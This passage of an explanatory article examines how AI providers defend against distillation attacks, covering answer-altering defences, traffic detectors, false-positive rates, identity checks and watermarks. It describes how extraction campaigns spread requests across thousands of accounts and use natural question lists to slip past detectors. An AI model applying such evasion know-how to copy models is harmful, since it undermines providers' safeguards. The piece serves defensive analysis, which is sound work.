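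The anonymous report that stronger safeguards had delayed Zhipu's GLM-5.5 gives the claim a little outside support. Anthropic says it achieved the fall by controlling how reasoning data moves between accounts, blocking extraction attempts with a two-stage classifier, and restricting persistent abusers with bans, usage limits and charges for blocked requests. It says the classifier wrongly blocks less than 0.1% of legitimate use.

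The Tribune reports that Anthropic turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic. At Claude Opus 4.6's list prices, a trillion tokens would bring in between $5 million, if all were input, and $25 million, if all were output.

### Altering the answers

A provider can also change its model's answers so that a student learns less from them. Jiang's comparison of answers with and without their working was part of *DistillGuard*, which tests nine ways of doing this on the same two Qwen models. Jiang collected the teacher's answers to 3,000 mathematics problems, 3,000 programming problems and 4,000 general requests, applied one defence at a time, and trained a new student on each altered set. The altered answers also show what an honest customer would lose:

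cost = 1 − (teacher's score with the defence / teacher's score without it)

| Defence | Student's mathematics | Student's programming | Student's conversation (out of 10) | Average cost to customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 8.20 | – |
| Light paraphrasing | 66.0% | 92.7% | 8.08 | 3.0% |
| Medium paraphrasing | 63.4% | 90.9% | 8.24 | 3.4% |
| Heavy paraphrasing | 69.4% | 90.2% | 8.41 | 7.0% |
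| 5% wrong answers | 66.6% | 91.5% | 7.84 | 1.7% |
| 15% wrong answers | 65.6% | 89.0% | 7.75 | 5.2% |
| 30% wrong answers | 66.6% | 93.9% | 7.63 | 9.8% |
| Working removed | 31.4% | 93.9% | 7.74 | 31.1% |
| Answers cut at 512 tokens | 64.4% | 93.3% | 8.10 | 4.6% |
| Answers cut at 1,024 tokens | 67.4% | 89.0% | 8.11 | 1.4% |

Paraphrasing the teacher's answers barely affected the student, but it broke some of the programs the teacher wrote. Putting deliberate mistakes in the answers hurt honest customers more than the copier. When 30% of the answers were wrong, the teacher's mathematics score fell by 23.5% and the student's by less than 2%. A copier who checked the answers could also have discarded the wrong ones.

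Removing the working was the only defence that made a large difference, and only in mathematics. It also cut the teacher's own mathematics score from 78.4% to 12.6%. This is odd because Jiang applied each defence after the teacher had finished its answer, so deleting the working should not have made the final results less accurate. The filter may have damaged many of those results too, in which case part of the student's decline came from training on damaged answers. A company that lets its model reason in private and then shows the complete answer should lose much less accuracy.

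The October 2026 benchmark from Liu and colleagues covers six ways of copying and ten defences. Three of the defences alter answers to make them less useful to a copier. One of these, ADS, steers the teacher towards words that are less useful for training. DOGe retrains part of the teacher for the same purpose, and Trace Rewriting has a model rewrite each answer before the customer receives it. The researchers tried each against three ways of copying a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model with 1,000 questions. The table gives the change in the copy's average test score, in percentage points:

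| How the copier works | ADS | DOGe | Trace Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trains directly on the answers | −0.8 | −1.1 | −0.3 |
| Uses the answers to generate follow-up questions | −3.5 | +0.4 | −0.8 |
| Trains the copy to prefer the teacher's answers to its own | +0.6 | −0.2 | −0.6 |

At best, a defence lowered a copy's performance by 3.5 points, and the same defence slightly improved another copy. Most of the other changes are small enough to be due to chance.

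Diao and colleagues propose a defence that does not make any single customer's answers worse. A language model uses random numbers to choose among plausible words. In the simplest version of their method, every account gets the same sequence of random numbers, so a copier with 100 accounts collects much the same answers 100 times. If each of *K* accounts sends *T* requests, the bound on the copied model's error normally shrinks in proportion to 1/√(KT), but here it shrinks only as 1/√T. With 100 accounts, the bound is ten times larger than normal. The full version links the random numbers only when accounts ask similar questions, so it offers less protection against a copier who asks about many different things.

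Dai and Dong try to waste the copier's requests instead. When a customer's questions look like extraction, their software ends its answer by mentioning a true but useless fact, such as an obsolete medical theory, hoping the copier's program will ask about it next. Copies of GPT-4.1 agreed with the original 6.2% less on average, and test scores for honest use did not fall. But if the software flagged a doctor by mistake, the answers she received would end with irrelevant remarks about ancient medicine.

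### Spotting suspicious traffic

A provider that can recognise copiers does not have to alter anyone's answers. One question rarely gives a copier away, so Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, examine batches of 1,500. Their software converts each question into numbers that represent its meaning and compares the new batch with questions from past customers. If *k* measures how similar two questions are, from 0 to 1, then

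score = average k within the old batch + average k within the new batch − 2 × average k between the batches

Two batches of ordinary traffic score close to 0. If the averages were 0.40 within the old batch, 0.60 within the new one and 0.35 between them, the score would be 0.40 + 0.60 − 2 × 0.35 = 0.30. The software raises an alarm when the score is higher than 95% of the scores from comparing past customers' batches with one another.

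In tests on 14 combinations of copiers' and customers' questions, the detection method caught every batch that came entirely from a copier. It caught 93.7% of batches when copiers sent 10% of the questions, and 59.0% when they sent 5%. It wrongly flagged 0.3% of innocent batches, which was only about six out of roughly 2,100.

The method also depends on clean records of past traffic. When the researchers mixed in copiers' questions, making up 5% of the records, the software flagged 62.7% of innocent batches. A real provider could easily have this problem if it had missed an earlier copying campaign.

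The detector did less well in the October benchmark, which shares two authors with the detector paper. With batches of 50 questions, it caught every batch from the copier that generated follow-up questions, but none from the copier that used a fixed list. It may have missed these because 80% of the questions on the list came from real people's conversations with chatbots. Xiaomi, which allegedly replayed its customers' conversations to Claude, would have sent similarly natural questions. The small batches probably don't explain the failure, since the detector caught nearly all undiluted attacks in the original tests even with batches of 100.

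This detector raised no false alarms in the benchmark, but it was tested on only four innocent batches. A detector that wrongly flagged half of all innocent batches would still have a 1 in 16 chance of passing that test.

### How a good detector flags honest customers

Even a very accurate detector makes many mistakes when copiers are rare. Suppose a provider has a million accounts that send enough questions to check, and copiers control 1,000 of them. A detector that catches every copier and wrongly flags 0.3% of honest customers would flag

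1,000 + 0.003 × 999,000 = 1,000 + 2,997 = 3,997 accounts

Three quarters of these would belong to honest customers. The proportion depends mainly on how common copiers are:

| Copiers among a million accounts | Copiers flagged | Honest customers flagged | Honest share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 2,970 | 23% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,997 | 75% |
| 100 | 100 | 3,000 | 97% |

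Anthropic puts its classifier's false alarm rate at no more than 0.1%. At a rate of 0.1%, half of the flagged accounts in the middle row would still be honest. If the figure refers to requests instead of accounts, a customer whose coding agent sends 2,000 requests a day could have up to two of them wrongly blocked daily.

Repeated checks would flag more honest customers by mistake. If the provider checked every account once a day and the errors were independent, a 0.3% false positive rate would flag 8.6% of honest customers within a month, or about 86,000 people. But the errors would more likely fall repeatedly on a smaller group whose work is unusual but innocent, such as companies that translate technical manuals.

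A more sensitive detector can also raise more false alarms. Another method in the same tests caught 70.5% of the batches in which copiers sent 5% of the questions, but it flagged 14.2% of innocent batches, which in this example would be about 142,000 honest customers. A provider should therefore investigate an alarm before banning anyone.

### Identity checks and shared warnings

Copiers can spread their requests across so many accounts that each sends only a few. OpenAI described a July 2026 campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning, with people associated with Moonshot at its core. More than 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests during a two-day peak, about four each, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. OpenAI stopped the campaign by 28 July, four weeks after it began, and said the attempts had not necessarily succeeded.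 Zhipu, by contrast, used only 273 accounts during its ten days of cleaning data with Claude, and each sent about 280 requests a day, according to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026). A limit on requests per account might slow Zhipu but would not affect the July campaign.

Bans achieve little if a copier can easily open new accounts. OpenAI says it acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts every week. Identity checks would make each replacement more expensive, and they work best alongside fast detection, which forces copiers to replace accounts more often. The campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in February averaged about 670 exchanges per account. If a check had added $50 to the cost of opening each of the 24,000 accounts, the copiers would have paid an extra $1.2 million, or 7.5 cents per exchange. If Anthropic had also banned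 each account after 100 exchanges, the copiers would have needed 160,000 accounts and paid an extra $8 million.

Identity checks don't stop someone from using a stolen key, because the key belongs to a customer who has already passed the check. They also exclude honest people who lack the right documents or have good reason not to give them to an American company.

Companies can also warn one another. OpenAI shares technical signs of copying with other providers, and reported its findings on the July campaign to the Frontier Model Forum and the government. Sharing helps because, according to the NSA, CISA and FBI, copiers spread their requests across several providers to avoid detection. Anthropic wants cloud companies to take part too, since they see traffic that the model's developer may not. But if companies acted on one another's warnings without checking them, a customer wrongly flagged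 by one could lose access to all of them.

### Watermarks

A watermark might help a provider prove that its model was copied, though it does not prevent copying. Liu and colleagues tested three methods that hide a statistical signal in a model's answers and then look for it in a model trained on those answers, but none was reliable.

One method, Radioactivity, calculates the probability of seeing such a strong signal in a model that never trained on marked answers. A very low probability is supposed to be strong evidence that the model did train on them. The probability was 2.5 in 100 million for one student trained on marked answers, but it was 2.6 in 100 million for a matching student trained on unmarked ones. With another way of copying, the student trained on unmarked answers looked more suspicious than the other one.

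These student models trained on only 1,000 answers, and a signal might be clearer after training on millions. Even so, a company that relied on such a test could make a false accusation with great confidence.

The benchmark also includes a test that needs no watermark and compares models' answers to 508 diagnostic questions. The three copies agreed with the original 25%, 25% and 47% of the time, while four supposedly unrelated models agreed with it 28% to 71% of the time. The comparison was rather unfair, because three of those four came from the same Qwen family as the original. But a Chinese laboratory accused of copying Claude could similarly object that models can resemble each other for reasons other than copying.

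### The burden on outside researchers

Researchers who test AI models often act like people trying to copy them, sending thousands of similar questions, repeating each one several times and saving every answer. Those who look for weaknesses in a provider's protections have to attempt what the provider forbids. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reports that security researchers found a flaw at OpenAI that leaked protected reasoning. A provider that automatically banned such researchers would learn about fewer of its own mistakes. It could exempt those who register, but it would then be choosing who may examine its products.

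Hiding a model's reasoning also makes some research impossible. Outside researchers cannot tell from a summary whether the full reasoning matched the answer. The *s1* experiment, an open study of how little data a student model needs, relied on reasoning traces from a Google model. Researchers who want to repeat it now have more reason to use a teacher model such as R1, because DeepSeek publishes the model's reasoning and allows distillation. The American defences may therefore push some academic work towards Chinese models.

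### Resold conversations

In *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, Martindale (2026) suggests that direct attacks may be simple enough to stop, but that the trade in other people's conversations is much harder to prevent. SenseTime allegedly bought transcripts of such conversations. The customers who wrote them may have been seeking help with real problems, so their requests gave the provider no reason for suspicion, and the transcripts are sold later on someone else's server.

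Bans, usage limits and traffic detectors do little to stop this trade in transcripts. Hiding the model's reasoning helps more, because intermediaries can sell only the text they receive. If providers had a watermark that worked, it would also remain in the transcripts. Providers could forbid apps and routing services from selling their logs, and audit the larger ones, but proxy operators who already use stolen cards would ignore such a rule.

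Buyers of saved conversations are limited to the questions customers asked, which may not cover the skills the buyers' own models lack. Until recently, a laboratory could avoid that problem by sending its own questions. If direct extraction has fallen as sharply as Anthropic reports, saved conversations have become more valuable, and intermediaries have more reason to keep and sell them.
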